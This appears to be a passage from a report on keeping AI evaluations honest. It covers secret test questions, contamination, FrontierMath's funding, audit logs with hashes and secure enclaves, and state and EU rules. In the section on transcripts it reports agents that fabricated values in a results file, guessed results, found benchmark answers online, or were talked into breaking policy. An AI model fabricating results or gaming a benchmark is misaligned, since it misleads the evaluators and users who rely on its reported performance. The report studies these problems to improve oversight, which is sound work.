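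Lazear's analysis is about how much people learn. An AI evaluator also wants to find out how good a model is. Announcing the questions undermines this even where it improves learning, because passing the 10 announced topics is no longer a sign of competence on the other 90. So the argument for secrecy is stronger for measurement than for teaching.

#### Deliberate vagueness

Evaluators can also hide how much each part of a test will count. Jeremy Bentham recommended something like this for the British civil service in 1830, arguing that candidates who do not know what an exam will cover have to prepare for everything that might be on it. Ederer and colleagues work out when hiding the weights succeeds.

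In their model, an employer wants a worker to balance effort between two tasks, but only the worker knows which one is easier for them. If the employer announces how much each task pays, and pay rises in proportion to performance, the worker concentrates too much on the easier task. Letting the worker choose from a menu of such contracts does not solve the problem. The employer can instead announce two pay scales, each favouring a different task, and promise to pick between them at random. A worker who dislikes risk will then put effort into both tasks.

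Suppose, with invented numbers, that a developer has a budget of 100, and that a one-point improvement costs 1 in coding and 1.25 in honesty. If the evaluator announces that both count equally, the developer scores highest by spending everything on coding, which gets it 100 points there and none in honesty. Now suppose the evaluator will toss a coin and count only one of them. If the developer values a score at its square root, so that each extra point is worth less than the last, it does best with about 56 points in coding and 36 in honesty. A developer that cared only about its average score would still spend everything on coding.

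This is why vagueness fails if the agent is not risk-averse enough. Ederer and colleagues show that it also does worse than a transparent scheme if the agent has no private information, or if the employer does not care enough about balance. Vagueness always has a cost, because the agent wants compensation for the extra risk. It works best when the agent only slightly prefers one task, or when the agent is very risk-averse and performance is easy to measure accurately.

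It is hard to say how risk-averse AI developers are. A company with dozens of benchmark results to choose from can disregard one bad score, but it has more to lose from a failed safety test that delays a flagship model. Ederer and colleagues' model also leaves out lobbying. They find that a scheme in which the employer picks the weights afterwards works in much the same way as the coin toss, but if an evaluator did that, every developer would lobby it over which weights were fair. A random draw that the evaluator commits to beforehand keeps the uncertainty without inviting lobbying.

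An evaluator who can measure coding and honesty separately has a simpler remedy. It could publish a minimum score for each, so that a developer could not make up for a low honesty score with a high coding score. Ederer and colleagues concentrate on schemes in which pay rises in proportion to performance, and those schemes exclude such minimums. Companies that face legal penalties also have a fair claim to know the standard in advance, and a published minimum lets them know it.

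### Publishing the rule and renewing the questions

An evaluator can publish the scoring rule, subject matter, harness and pass mark, but keep the individual questions secret and replace them regularly. Developers then have little to argue about and no questions to memorise. They also know what sort of competence they need, because the range of questions is described, so they face less risk than if the criteria were vague.

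Using more questions reduces that risk. If a model would answer half of all possible questions correctly, its score has a standard error of 5 percentage points on 100 random questions and about 1.6 on 1,000. A large secret sample can therefore be both hard to memorise and fair to the developer. It doesn't ensure balance by itself, because a developer who knows that 60% of the questions are about coding can still neglect the rest.

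Hiding the questions also isn't enough if they closely resemble published ones. A developer can have a model write new puzzles in the same style, possibly millions of them, solve them, check the answers automatically and train on the results. The ARC Prize Foundation believes something like this happened, intentionally or not, with its two earlier benchmarks. For ARC-AGI-3, it used the public games only as a demonstration and deliberately made the hidden ones different. *ARC-AGI-3* lists 25 public games, 55 for testing commercial models and another 55 for a competition, whereas the previous benchmark had about ten public tasks for every private one.

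Testing a commercial model exposes the questions to its developer, so ARC Prize calls the games it uses for such tests "semi-private". It requires developers to agree not to retain the data, and plans to release a new version of the benchmark roughly every year.

New questions help an evaluator to measure how much has leaked. Suppose a model answers a share p of unfamiliar questions correctly, and a share c of the old questions has leaked, all of which it now gets right. Its score on the old questions is:

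c + (1−c)p

If a share c of the old questions has leaked, and a model answers all of those correctly and a share p of the rest, it scores p + c(1−p) on the old questions. It scores p on new questions of equal difficulty, so the gap between the two scores is c(1−p). If the model gets 52% on the old questions and 40% on the new ones, the gap is 0.12. Dividing that by 1−p, or 0.6, gives c = 0.2, so about a fifth of the old questions have leaked.

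The calculation fails if the two sets differ in difficulty by an unknown amount. The foundation watches the gap between its public and semi-private games for signs of a leak, but its documents are inconsistent about which are harder. *ARC-AGI-3* describes the private games as significantly harder, while the ARC Prize policy describes the public games as harder. Sol's scores on the official harness, 13.3% on the public games and 7.8% on the semi-private ones, fit the first description. Until the foundation resolves this, a change in the gap will be hard to interpret.

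Secrecy also makes a test's faults harder for outsiders to find, as the SWE-bench audits show. OpenAI could find the faulty tests because the tasks were public, and anyone could check its findings. If a third of the questions in a secret test were broken, outsiders would see only the scores. An evaluator can reduce this problem by publishing old questions once it has replaced them, and by publishing a digital fingerprint of the secret ones so that nobody can swap them unnoticed. Outsiders could then find mistakes, but only after people had relied on the results.

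### Who sees the secret questions

A secret test gives power to whoever holds the questions. FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems that Epoch AI announced in November 2024, was supposed to be safe from contamination because the problems were unpublished. The next month OpenAI announced a record score for its o3 model, and it became public that OpenAI had paid for the benchmark.

The full terms came out only in January 2025. According to Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, OpenAI had commissioned and owned 300 problems. It had access to the problems and solutions, except for a set of 50 for which it would receive only the problems. Epoch AI could test any model and publish the result, but needed OpenAI's written permission to share the questions and answers with anyone else.

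Epoch AI also needed OpenAI's permission to disclose the company's involvement, which it requested before the November announcement and received shortly before the o3 announcement. The agreement did not stop Epoch AI from telling the mathematicians who wrote the problems that an AI company was the sponsor, but many of them did not know. *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, claims that most contributors believed the questions would stay entirely private and that only Epoch AI would run the test. Some might have declined to write problems for an AI developer.

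OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on the material. But a developer can benefit from a test without training on it. It can see which branches of mathematics its model is weak in and find other training data for them. It can also try several versions of a model and keep the one that scores best, which introduces the selection bias described for leaderboards. There is no public evidence that OpenAI did either with o3, but nobody outside could check.

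FrontierMath guarded against gaming less well than a public test would have. When questions are on the internet, every developer can study them and readers know to be suspicious. With FrontierMath, one developer could study most of the questions, its rivals could not, and readers thought nobody could. A critic who suspected an error in the problems would also have needed that developer's consent to see them.

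Epoch AI acknowledged that it had not communicated clearly enough and promised to tell future contributors about funding and access before they take part. It had approached several possible funders, and OpenAI contributed technical expertise as well as money. The benchmark might not exist without such a sponsor, because hundreds of original research-level problems are expensive to produce. But a developer can help pay for a test without getting access to it. The ARC Prize Foundation accepts donations from AI developers too, and its policy is that donors get no privileged access to the hidden games. Its staff must also stay out of decisions about any developer in which they have a personal interest.

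Epoch AI's main remedy was the 50 problems with withheld solutions, but they were not ready when OpenAI announced o3. Elliot Glazer, Epoch AI's lead mathematician, said he believed that OpenAI had reported its score accurately. But The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3* quotes him as saying that Epoch AI "can't vouch for it" until it had tested the model on the held-out set.

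Such a set can reveal only a large advantage from having seen the solutions. If a model can solve a quarter of the problems without having seen them solved, its score on 50 has a standard error of about 6 points. The difference between that score and its score on the other 250 has a standard error of nearly 7 points, so Epoch AI would need a gap of around 13 points to be fairly sure that the model had benefited from seeing the solutions. OpenAI would also have the 50 problem statements, and a company that employs mathematicians could have them work out the answers. A set that no developer has seen in any form would be a better check.

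### Companies that sell training data and run tests

Some of the firms best placed to write secret tests also sell training data. Scale AI, the usual example, pays experts to write and grade the material that developers train models on. It also runs a leaderboard called SEAL, with its own unpublished prompts and expert graders. *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* points out that OpenAI and Cohere, whose models Scale AI ranked, appeared among its customers. In 2025 Meta, another developer, bought a 49% stake in Scale AI.

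Such a firm could choose questions that suit its customers, or sell data that resembles its own test. Since the questions are secret, an outsider would struggle to notice either. But *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* argues that bias can arise even if the firm keeps selling data separate from running the test. A model trained on answers that graders spent months writing will acquire some of their habits and tastes, so its answers will look good to them when they later grade it.

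The blog post simulated this with two imaginary firms, using GPT-4o as one firm's experts and Claude 3.5 Sonnet as the other's. The two had nearly equal ratings on Chatbot Arena, so neither firm had clearly better experts. Each firm answered 10,000 instructions, and one copy of a model was trained on each set of answers. Both firms then judged the two models' replies to 805 new queries.

| Judge | Preferred the model trained on GPT-4o's answers | Preferred the model trained on Claude's answers |
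|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 50.7% | 49.3% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 39.1% | 60.9% |

In Arena-style ratings, the model trained on Claude's answers trailed the other by only 7 points when GPT-4o was the judge, but led by 81 points when Claude was the judge. Neither judge had seen the test queries in advance or tried to favour either model.

The simulation shows that the judges differed, but not which one was biased. The model trained on Claude's answers may really have been better and GPT-4o failed to recognize it, or Claude may have overrated answers in its own style. AI models also tend to prefer their own writing, and that tendency may be stronger than any similar one among human experts, who disagree with one another and move between employers. The effect in a real company could therefore be much smaller.

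*Peeking Behind Closed Doors* recommends disclosing which developers buy a firm's data. Readers would then at least know where to be careful, but disclosure would not remove a bias that works through the graders' taste. To reduce that bias, the firm could keep separate staff for training data and for tests. It could also have another firm's graders judge a sample of the same answers. If both groups ranked the models in the same order, readers could worry less that the firm's graders favored models trained on its data.

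## Records that let outsiders check an evaluation

People who read the result of a secret test usually see only a score and have to trust the evaluator for the rest. Even when the questions are public, readers may not know how many runs the evaluator made or what the developer asked it to change. An audit trail can fill these gaps with a record of plans, runs, scores and edits that lets an outsider reconstruct how the evaluator reached its verdict. The evaluator keeps its discretion, but outsiders are more likely to notice if somebody has influenced it.

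### What to record

| Entry | What it can expose |
|---|---|
| Dated plan, with the scoring rule and pass mark | Someone changed the rule after seeing a result |
| Exact model version and the company hosting it | The developer submitted one model and released another |
| Harness and settings | The setup favoured a particular model |
| Every run and its purpose | The evaluator reported only the convenient runs |
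| Raw transcripts | The model cheated, or the evaluator excused a failure |
| Scoring code and each grading decision | The evaluator made exceptions for some answers |
| Contacts with the developer | A complaint came just before a decision changed |
| Changes between drafts | The developer's comments softened the report |
| Redactions, with reasons | The developer withheld bad news as confidential |

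Software can produce most of these entries automatically. Contacts and draft changes take more discipline to record, but they are the entries most likely to reveal lobbying. They show the order of events but not the cause. If an evaluator raises a score the day after a call from the developer, the developer may have applied pressure or pointed out a real mistake, and a reader who knows about the call can ask which happened.

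A model's name may not identify the version an evaluator tested. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) describes how Together AI, a company that hosts other developers' models, started serving a new version of DeepSeek R1 on its release day under the same address as the old one. Evaluators who tested "DeepSeek R1" there before and after that day tested different models. Another service, OpenRouter, could by default use a more heavily compressed copy of a model for some requests than for others. Neither company was necessarily trying to game evaluations, but a developer could make a similar switch to do so, and an evaluator that recorded only the model's name would have no evidence of it.

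### A plan, a hash and three runs

An evaluator can use a cryptographic hash function to prove that it wrote its plan in advance without revealing the plan to the developer. The function turns a file of any length into a short string of characters. The same file always gives the same string, changing even a comma gives a completely different one, and nobody has a practical way to make a different file with the same string.

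Suppose an evaluator wants to know whether a model can carry out cyberattacks. Its plan is to run a set of tasks three times, average the scores, and recommend extra safeguards if the average is 50% or more. The developer would like to avoid the safeguards. The evaluator proceeds as follows:

1. It adds a long random string to the plan and the scoring script, and publishes the hash of the whole file.
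2. It receives the model. Before each run, it enters the run's number, time, model version and purpose in a log.
3. After each run, it adds the hash of the transcripts to the log.
4. Each entry also includes the hash of the entry before it, and an outside organisation keeps a copy of the newest hash.
5. With its report, the evaluator publishes the plan, the script, the random string and the log.

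The random string is needed because plans are easy to guess. Without it, a developer that knew everything except the pass mark could hash a hundred versions of the plan and see which one matched. Cryptographers call the resulting hash a commitment. As Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues (2026) explain in *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice*, a commitment must reveal nothing about its contents and must be practically impossible to pass off later as a commitment to something else.

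Suppose the three runs score 46%, 61% and 49%. The average is 52%, so the plan calls for extra safeguards. The evaluator reports only the first and third runs, which average 47.5%, and recommends no extra safeguards.

A reader can hash the published file and confirm that the plan required three runs and a pass mark of 50%. The log lists three runs, but the report omits the second. The reader does not know the missing score, but 55% or more would reverse the verdict, because 46, 49 and 55 average 50, and that possibility is reason enough to ask for the transcripts. If the evaluator provides altered transcripts, their hash will not match the log. If the evaluator deletes the log's second entry and renumbers the third, the newest hash will no longer match the outside organisation's copy.

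The evaluator may reply that the second run was only for debugging, so the evaluator has to record each run's purpose in the log before starting it.

These records would not show some kinds of influence. Before the evaluator published the plan's hash, the developer might have persuaded it to allow the model only ten minutes per task. The plan would match its hash and still be biased. Readers could criticise the time limit once they saw the plan, but they would not know who had suggested it. Similarly, the log shows that the second run is missing, but not that the developer made an unlogged phone call to say that run was a fluke.

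The evaluator could also cheat by publishing the hashes of two plans, one with a pass mark of 50% and one with 55%. If the average score were 52%, it would reveal only the second plan. To prevent this, evaluators would have to post their hashes in one public register, where readers could see that a second plan existed.

Runs outside the log are the hardest to rule out. An evaluator could make ten runs on another account and copy the three lowest-scoring ones into the log as if they were new. The outside organisation can prevent this copying by issuing a fresh random number at the start of each logged run, which the evaluator must use, for example, to set the order of the tasks. An old transcript would then have the tasks in the wrong order. The evaluator could still make extra runs and learn from them. The developer's servers would probably have a record of those runs, but a developer that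 liked the verdict would have no reason to mention them.

### Heart trials before and after registration

Medical researchers have used dated public plans for much longer. Before a clinical trial, they can enter its design in a public registry such as ClinicalTrials.gov and name a primary outcome, the main result for judging the treatment. Without this commitment, they can measure many things and emphasise whichever turned out best. If a useless treatment has a 2.5% chance of looking significantly beneficial on any one measure, it has about a 40% chance of doing so on at least one of 20 independent measures.

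Kaplan and Irvin (2015), in *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased*, examined 55 large trials of drugs and dietary supplements for heart disease, all funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. None of the trials published before 2000 were registered in advance, while all the later ones were registered before publication.

| Result on the primary outcome | Published before 2000 | Published in 2000 or later |
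|---|---|---|
| Significant benefit | 17 | 2 |
| No significant difference | 12 | 22 |
| Significant harm | 1 | 1 |

The share of trials that found a benefit fell from 57% to 8%. One reason may be that investigators in the later trials could not choose their main result afterwards. Twelve of those 25 trials reported a significant benefit on some cardiovascular measure other than the primary outcome. If the investigators had been free to choose, at least 48% of the later trials could have claimed success, which is not far below the earlier rate.

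Kaplan and Irvin also checked some other explanations for the fall. Later trials compared treatments with placebos about as often as earlier ones, so tougher comparisons do not explain it. Drug companies helped to pay for or supply 23 of the 25 later trials, which should have made favourable results more likely.

But other things also changed around 2000, so a before-and-after comparison cannot isolate the effect of registration. Ordinary heart care improved, which left less room for a new treatment to help. The institute was also directly involved in nearly 80% of the later trials, whereas outside investigators had initiated most of the earlier ones. Kaplan and Irvin do not claim that registration caused the fall.

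Their definition of registration is also loose, because it includes any trial registered before publication, even one that had already begun. Judging by when they were first funded, 18 of the 25 later trials had started before 2000. Some investigators may therefore have declared their primary outcome partway through the trial, perhaps after seeing some of the data.

Studies in other fields found less effect from registration. *Association of trial registration with the results and conclusions of published trials* found that registered trials of new cancer drugs were as likely to favour the drug as unregistered ones. *Preregistration in practice* found that preregistered psychology studies were no less likely to report positive results, although they had larger samples. Many researchers also register late or never. In a German dataset described in *Registration quality and availability of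 publications for clinical trials in Germany*, researchers had registered about 59% of clinical trials in advance.

Registration therefore probably accounts for only part of the fall in the heart trials. The twelve trials with favourable secondary results are better evidence than the fall itself, because their investigators had an attractive alternative result and did not present it as the main one. AI developers have similar alternatives when they test a model on dozens of benchmarks. A plan that names the main benchmark in advance would make it harder to promote a different one later, provided somebody compares the plan with the report.

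### What transcripts reveal

A log of runs shows whether any scores are missing, but not whether the model earned the ones recorded. Checking that requires reading the transcripts, the step-by-step records of what the model wrote and did. Kapoor and colleagues ran nine models as agents on nine benchmarks, a total of 21,730 runs that cost about $40,000. They then searched the transcripts from four of the benchmarks with Docent, software that uses an AI model to find behaviour the user describes.

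Some agents had taken shortcuts. On AssistantBench, which tests whether agents can find information on the web, agents came across the benchmark's answers online in eight cases. At least two of those agents noticed the answer and carried on without using it, which no one could have learned from the score alone. On CORE-Bench, where agents have to reproduce the results of scientific papers, DeepSeek V3 could not get a program to run and typed made-up values into the file. OpenAI's o4-mini guessed some results from what it already knew.

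Other transcripts contained mistakes that would be expensive in real use. In a simulated airline customer service task, GPT-5 paid for a booking with the wrong payment method, and Claude Opus 4.1 charged $2,010 to a customer with a budget of $1,000. Benchmarks usually give an agent that makes such a mistake a score of zero, the same as an agent that declines to answer.

The most serious problem was in the evaluation itself. The airline benchmark came with an official agent, and Kapoor and colleagues learned from transcripts of its runs that the worked examples in its instructions were actual test items. The researchers had already spent about $1,000 on those runs, and they threw out all of the agent's results. This could happen without anyone being dishonest, and readers who saw only the scores could not have known about it.

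Docent's findings also need checking. People reviewed samples of 31 to 49 flagged transcripts on three benchmarks and agreed with 87% to 100% of the flags. They did not measure how many cases Docent had missed, so the true numbers could be higher. AI readers can be too trusting, as METR found when it used them in the Hugging Face inquiry.

Reading a small sample by hand usually catches common problems but often misses rare ones. If 5% of transcripts contain cheating, a person who reads 60 at random has about a 95% chance of finding an example. If only 0.5% do, the chance is 26%.

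In *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) examined 13 models on the airline benchmark and found faults in 25 of its 50 tasks. Nine tasks had a reference answer that contradicted the airline's policy, eight gave ambiguous instructions to the simulated customer, and eight had errors in the database or the grading. A task counted as reliably solved if an agent succeeded in all five attempts. On average, agents reliably solved 20.8% of all the tasks but 40.0% of the sound ones, which implies that they reliably solved under 2% of the faulty ones.

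This correction has a weakness, because Kirgis and colleagues began their search for faulty tasks with those that almost every agent failed, and removing such tasks raises the average score whether or not they are faulty. The new figure is credible because they also checked each task by hand and said what was wrong with it. A developer could abuse the same procedure by lobbying an evaluator to remove tasks its model failed as "faulty". The evaluator should therefore publish the reason for every removal and look for faults in the tasks that models pass as well as the ones they fail.

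Transcripts can also show differences between models with similar scores that would matter to a company choosing a customer service agent. GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 2.5 Flash did about equally well on the valid tasks, but simulated customers talked GPT-4 Turbo into breaking the airline's policy roughly four times as often as Gemini 2.5 Flash.

### Verifying a test that stays private

Publishing transcripts reveals the test questions, and even a secret test reveals them to the developer if it runs on the developer's servers. Evaluators could prevent this by running the model on their own computers, but developers rarely hand over their most valuable models. Secure hardware offers a way to keep the questions from the developer without the developer handing over the model.

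A secure enclave is a protected part of a computer that encrypts everything it holds in memory, so even the company that owns the computer cannot read it. The manufacturer builds a secret key into the chip. The chip uses this key to sign a hash of the software it is running, and anyone can check the signature. An evaluator and a developer can therefore confirm what the enclave will do with their files before they send any.

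*Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) reports a pilot of this method. Google supplied a closed model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, and the nonprofit MLCommons supplied private prompts from its safety benchmark, AILuminate. Each side checked the signed hash, approved the code and sent its encrypted files into the enclave. The evaluator received the overall results, and the enclave then shut down. Either side could hide parts of its code that used only approved functions, none of which could send data out.

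The method still requires trust, because the protection fails if the company that runs the computers colludes with the chip's manufacturer, or if someone finds a flaw in the chip or the software. In the pilot, Google owned both the model and the cloud service, so MLCommons had to trust the chip manufacturers not to help Google read MLCommons's prompts. The demonstration would have been more convincing on another company's cloud, where the enclave should still have protected Google's model.

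Cost may not be a major obstacle. Trask and colleagues cite an earlier estimate that such enclaves add less than 5% to the computing required. Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025) reported far higher costs for their *Attestable Audits* prototype, which ran without specialised AI chips. Processing 100,000 tokens cost $5.80 in their enclave, about 48 times the $0.12 it cost on an ordinary AI chip. They expected suitable chips to reduce the overhead to about five times. They also had to use a compressed version of a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, and noted that enclaves could not yet span the multiple AI chips that the largest models need.

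The prototype posts the signed result in a public log, together with hashes of the model and the test. A customer who later uses the model in another enclave can check that it is the one that received the published score. This check would prevent a developer from having one version tested and quietly selling another.

If an enclave returns only total scores, though, nobody outside can read the transcripts, so mistakes like those in the airline benchmark would go unnoticed. The evaluator could run software inside the enclave that counts the transcripts containing suspected cheating, but the evaluator would have to trust that software without examining the cases it flagged.

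A zero-knowledge proof avoids the need to trust a chip. It proves mathematically that a particular model produced a particular answer, and reveals nothing else about the model, but it takes a lot of computing. *Toward Web 4.0* (2026) reports that a system called zkLLM can prove one run of a 13-billion-parameter model on a text of 2,048 tokens in just under 15 minutes. At that speed, a test with 1,000 short questions would take about ten days, and an agent's transcript can be hundreds of times longer than one question. *Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Inference of Models* (2025) applied a proof system to the much larger DeepSeek-V3, but it was still slow on ordinary processors. According to *Beyond Training* (2026), proofs for leading models cost orders of magnitude too much for commercial use.

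Even a valid proof covers only the questions in the test. Luck and colleagues found that a model certified as over 99% accurate on questions its developer already knew could score below 30% on new ones. The developer should therefore have to commit to its model before seeing the questions.

### Reporting standards

Government AI institutes from nine countries and the European Union have published shared guidance that covers record-keeping, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, through the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Under this guidance, evaluators should record the model version, its provider, the exact version of the test code and all relevant settings. They should also label each run as debugging, development or final, and keep the full logs, including those of any AI model that graded the answers.

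The guidance also covers the choice of prompts and settings, which evaluators usually vary to get the best out of a model. If they choose the settings that score highest on the final questions, the score is partly luck. The network recommends adjusting the settings on 70% to 80% of the questions and using the rest only for the final result. Evaluators should also record which settings they discarded and why, so that readers can see whether one developer's model was tested with, say, fifty setups and a rival's with only two.

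This is advice, and it has gaps. It covers automatically graded tests, but leaves out attempts to break a model's safeguards and most problems specific to testing agents. It tells evaluators to keep their logs but does not require them to publish any. It also acknowledges that small evaluators may be unable to do everything, but does not specify what they should do first. Audit cards and AEF-1 cover some of what is missing, such as who the evaluator was and what access it had.

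The two published versions of METR's review of Anthropic's risk report show how the developer's response changed the review, which none of these standards would reveal. Each version has an appendix that describes how METR did the review and lists the differences between the versions. Readers can see which criticisms METR removed after Anthropic agreed to revise its report, and judge whether the revisions justified removing them. METR also promised a further update if Anthropic's final text contained changes that materially affected METR's opinion.

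Publishing two versions takes almost no effort, and other evaluators could easily do the same. But comparing finished versions doesn't show which paragraphs an evaluator cut from its first draft. An evaluator could keep every draft it sent to the developer, along with the developer's comments, and publish a list of the changes that affected a finding or its emphasis. It should probably not publish every draft in full, because people write more cautiously when they expect strangers to read their first attempts.

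### Objections to open records

Keeping evaluation records secret is often justified. Published transcripts reveal test items, which future models may then learn. A model's raw reasoning can contain trade secrets, and rivals could train their own models on it. In a test of biological weapons knowledge, the most informative transcripts may be the most dangerous to publish. Records of conversations can also harm employees, who might lose their jobs for speaking frankly to an evaluator. A contact log can reduce that risk by listing the date, the topic and the employee's department, but not their name.

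Kirgis and colleagues propose removing identifying details and letting independent evaluators read the rest under controlled access. Brundage and colleagues suggest that only some members of an audit team see the most sensitive material, at the developer's premises and under a strict confidentiality agreement. An AI system could summarize material too sensitive even for that, but only as a last resort, since the auditors could not check what the summary had left out.

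A more basic objection is that nobody will read the records. The *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* transcripts contain 2.5 billion tokens. One person reading full-time at 250 words a minute would need about 60 years to finish them, though much of the text is probably repetition. Brundage and colleagues warn that auditing could turn into a "checkbox exercise". Extensive records can also make a weak evaluation look careful, and keeping them takes time that a small evaluator could spend on testing.

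A short summary at the front could give the number of runs the evaluator planned, made and reported, and list every departure from the plan and every redaction. In the worked example, the numbers would be three, three and two, so a reader would see within seconds that one run was not reported. Few people need to read the full records as long as anyone with a specific doubt can have the relevant part checked.

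### Sealed records

A regulator could do some of the checking. The evaluator would publish the summary and the hashes and keep the full records sealed. The regulator could open them after an accident or a complaint, or at random. Brundage and colleagues propose a similar arrangement for finished reports, in which the public gets a redacted version and the company's board and, in some cases, regulators get the full text. If the evaluator also kept the underlying records under seal, the regulator could check the report against the evidence.

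The regulator could hold only the hashes and demand the files when it wanted them. Storing the dangerous transcripts or secret questions itself would make it a target for thieves. If a file did not match its hash, the regulator would know that someone had altered it. An evaluator might claim to have lost an embarrassing file, so there would have to be a penalty for losing records, or a second copy somewhere else.

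Redactions could work the same way. The published report would mark each redaction and give a reason, and the evaluator would keep the removed text with its own hash. The regulator could then check whether a passage the developer called a trade secret was really an unfavourable finding. This would improve on the terms of OpenAI's monitoring review, which did not let the researchers disclose on their own that the company had redacted anything.

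Random checks can deter cheating even if the regulator opens few records. If it opens one in ten, and an evaluator hides a run in each of ten evaluations, there is a 65% chance that the regulator will open the record of at least one of those evaluations. The regulator would still need staff who understand the records, and such people are scarce and can earn far more at a developer.

Sealing the records also gives some of the discretion to the regulator, which decides what files to open and what counts as a serious discrepancy. Developers would then have reason to lobby the regulator, as Milgrom and Roberts would predict. Selecting files at random removes the regulator's discretion over which ones to open. The regulator could also publish how many records it opened, how many failed to match their hashes and how many redactions it found unjustified, without revealing the records' contents.

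## How laws and official schemes set criteria and choose evaluators

METR and Apollo could examine OpenAI's unreleased models in 2026 only because the company agreed. Legislators in Europe and the United States have begun to require some outside evaluation, and governments have also set up voluntary schemes. Every scheme needs rules on who writes the criteria, who picks and pays the evaluator, what the public can read, and how evaluators that report unfavorable findings are protected.

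| | EU AI Act: evaluations by the European Commission | Illinois SB 315 | California SB 813 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stage | Draft procedure of March 2026 | Signed July 2026, audits from 2028 | Signed September 2026, state criteria due by 2028 |
| Who writes the criteria | The Commission decides what to examine | The developer, on topics the act lists | Evaluators propose methods, and a state agency decides which evaluators qualify |
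| Who picks the evaluator | The Commission | The developer, which also pays | The developer, which may also pay, if it wants an assessment |
| What the public can read | No duty to publish findings | The developer's summary and a redacted report | No duty to publish an assessment |
| Protection for bad news | The developer cannot replace the evaluator | Pay cannot depend on the result | Pay cannot depend on the result |

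### Illinois: an audit against the developer's own promises

According to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026), Illinois became the first American state to require yearly outside audits of large AI developers when its governor signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026. The law, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, requires audits only of companies that train very large models and have annual revenue above $500 million.

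The act requires each large developer to publish a framework that describes how it approaches ten matters, such as defining dangerous capabilities and using outside evaluators, and then to comply with it. The act sets no safety standard that a model must meet, so the auditor largely checks the developer against its own framework.

This rewards vague drafting. A developer that promises outside evaluators at least 20 working days with each new model breaks its promise by giving them 15, but one that promises "sufficient time" can give them five and argue that it complied. The auditor who judges that argument may want the developer to hire it again next year. The developer must publish any material change to its framework within 30 days and justify it, so it cannot quietly weaken a precise promise, but it might never make a precise promise in the first place.

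The auditor has a legal right to all the materials it reasonably needs, which no voluntary evaluator has. The developer can require the auditor to read them on the developer's premises and can restrict copying and note-taking. Neither company may have a financial interest in the other, but the act does not define "financial interest", so it is unclear whether a lucrative consulting contract counts. The act also bans pay that depends on the result, though that ban alone would not have been enough in Gujarat.

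The developer publishes the auditor's report and writes the summary that most people will read. It may redact trade secrets and material that affects cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but must describe and justify each redaction. The act entitles the state's emergency agency and attorney general only to a redacted copy, although Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026), a law firm's guide for clients, says that the state receives the audit report. Officials who suspected that a redaction hid an unfavourable finding would have to obtain the full text another way, such as through an investigation. The full text should still exist, because the developer must keep an unredacted copy for as long as it deploys a frontier model and for five years afterwards.

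Cooley warns that these reports could become "roadmaps for regulators" and evidence in lawsuits, so a developer has good reason to prefer an auditor who writes cautiously. A developer can also hire a different auditor after a harsh report. The act's whistleblower section protects certain employees of the developer but does not mention the auditor. A developer that skips the audit or does not follow its own framework faces a penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation, which is at most 0.2% of a year's revenue for the smallest company covered.

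### The European Union: broad access, little publication

Independent experts wrote the EU's code of practice after consulting developers, researchers and campaign groups. Developers of general-purpose models can sign it to show that they comply with the AI Act. Signatories agree to have qualified outsiders evaluate their riskiest models, unless a model is at least as safe as one already assessed or they searched early and found no qualified evaluator. The second exemption is reasonable while evaluators are scarce, but it gives developers less reason to offer terms that a good evaluator would accept.

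The code requires "appropriate" access, which can mean "best practice", "the state of the art" or "more innovative" processes. Charnock and colleagues propose a level of access to match each phrase:

- At the lowest level, evaluators can query the model and learn a little about it, which might be enough for a minor update.
- At the middle level, they also see some of its internal workings and substantial documentation, which would suit a large improvement in capability.
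- At the highest level, they can inspect the model's internals fully and retrain it. This would suit a model whose release depends on the verdict.

This scale would turn much of what Kaplow calls a standard into a rule. Someone would still have to decide whether a new model is a minor update, and its developer would have an incentive to say that it is.

The Commission can also evaluate models itself or appoint experts to do so. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, welcomed the proposed procedure's broad powers in *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on Evaluations and Enforcement Proceedings* (2026). The Commission could demand the model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts), its hosting systems and any access the developer gives its own employees. It could also make the developer switch off logging that would reveal the tests.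 These powers go well beyond what Transluce accepted at OpenAI.

The draft's rules on conflicts of interest were weaker. They required the Commission to consider an expert's ties to a developer over the previous 12 months, but did not require experts to declare their conflicts. The European Medicines Agency excludes experts who worked for the pharmaceutical industry in the past three years and publishes experts' declarations.

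Uuk recommended letting people move straight from jobs with developers into evaluation until August 2028, because so few others have the skills. Uuk also recommended barring all evaluators from working for developers for 12 months after their evaluation work ends. Treating past and future jobs differently makes sense, since only a future employer can still reward a lenient report.

The draft did not require the Commission to publish its findings, and it set no minimum length for an evaluation. Uuk asked for published summaries with trade secrets removed. Companies that build on a model may notice a fault before any evaluator does. He wanted the names of those that complain kept secret, because the developer could raise their prices or cut off their access.

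### California: qualified evaluators, but no duty to use them

California has decided to define who counts as a competent AI evaluator before requiring anyone to hire one. *SB 813* (GovBuddy, 2026) requires the state's Government Operations Agency to publish criteria by 2028 for "independent verification organizations", auditors with proven expertise in assessing AI risks. Applicants propose their own benchmarks and methods. Developers don't have to hire one of these auditors, but those that do may pay market rates. If a model harms someone, a court may consider that it passed an audit, but passing does not settle the case.

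A companion act, AB 1405, requires AI auditors to register with the agency. From 2029, no unregistered person may sell or conduct the audits the act covers. According to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), an auditor may not seek, negotiate or accept a job with a company while taking part in its audit. If a rule like this had applied to METR's November assessment of Anthropic, the evaluator who was in job talks with Anthropic would have had to end the talks or leave the team.

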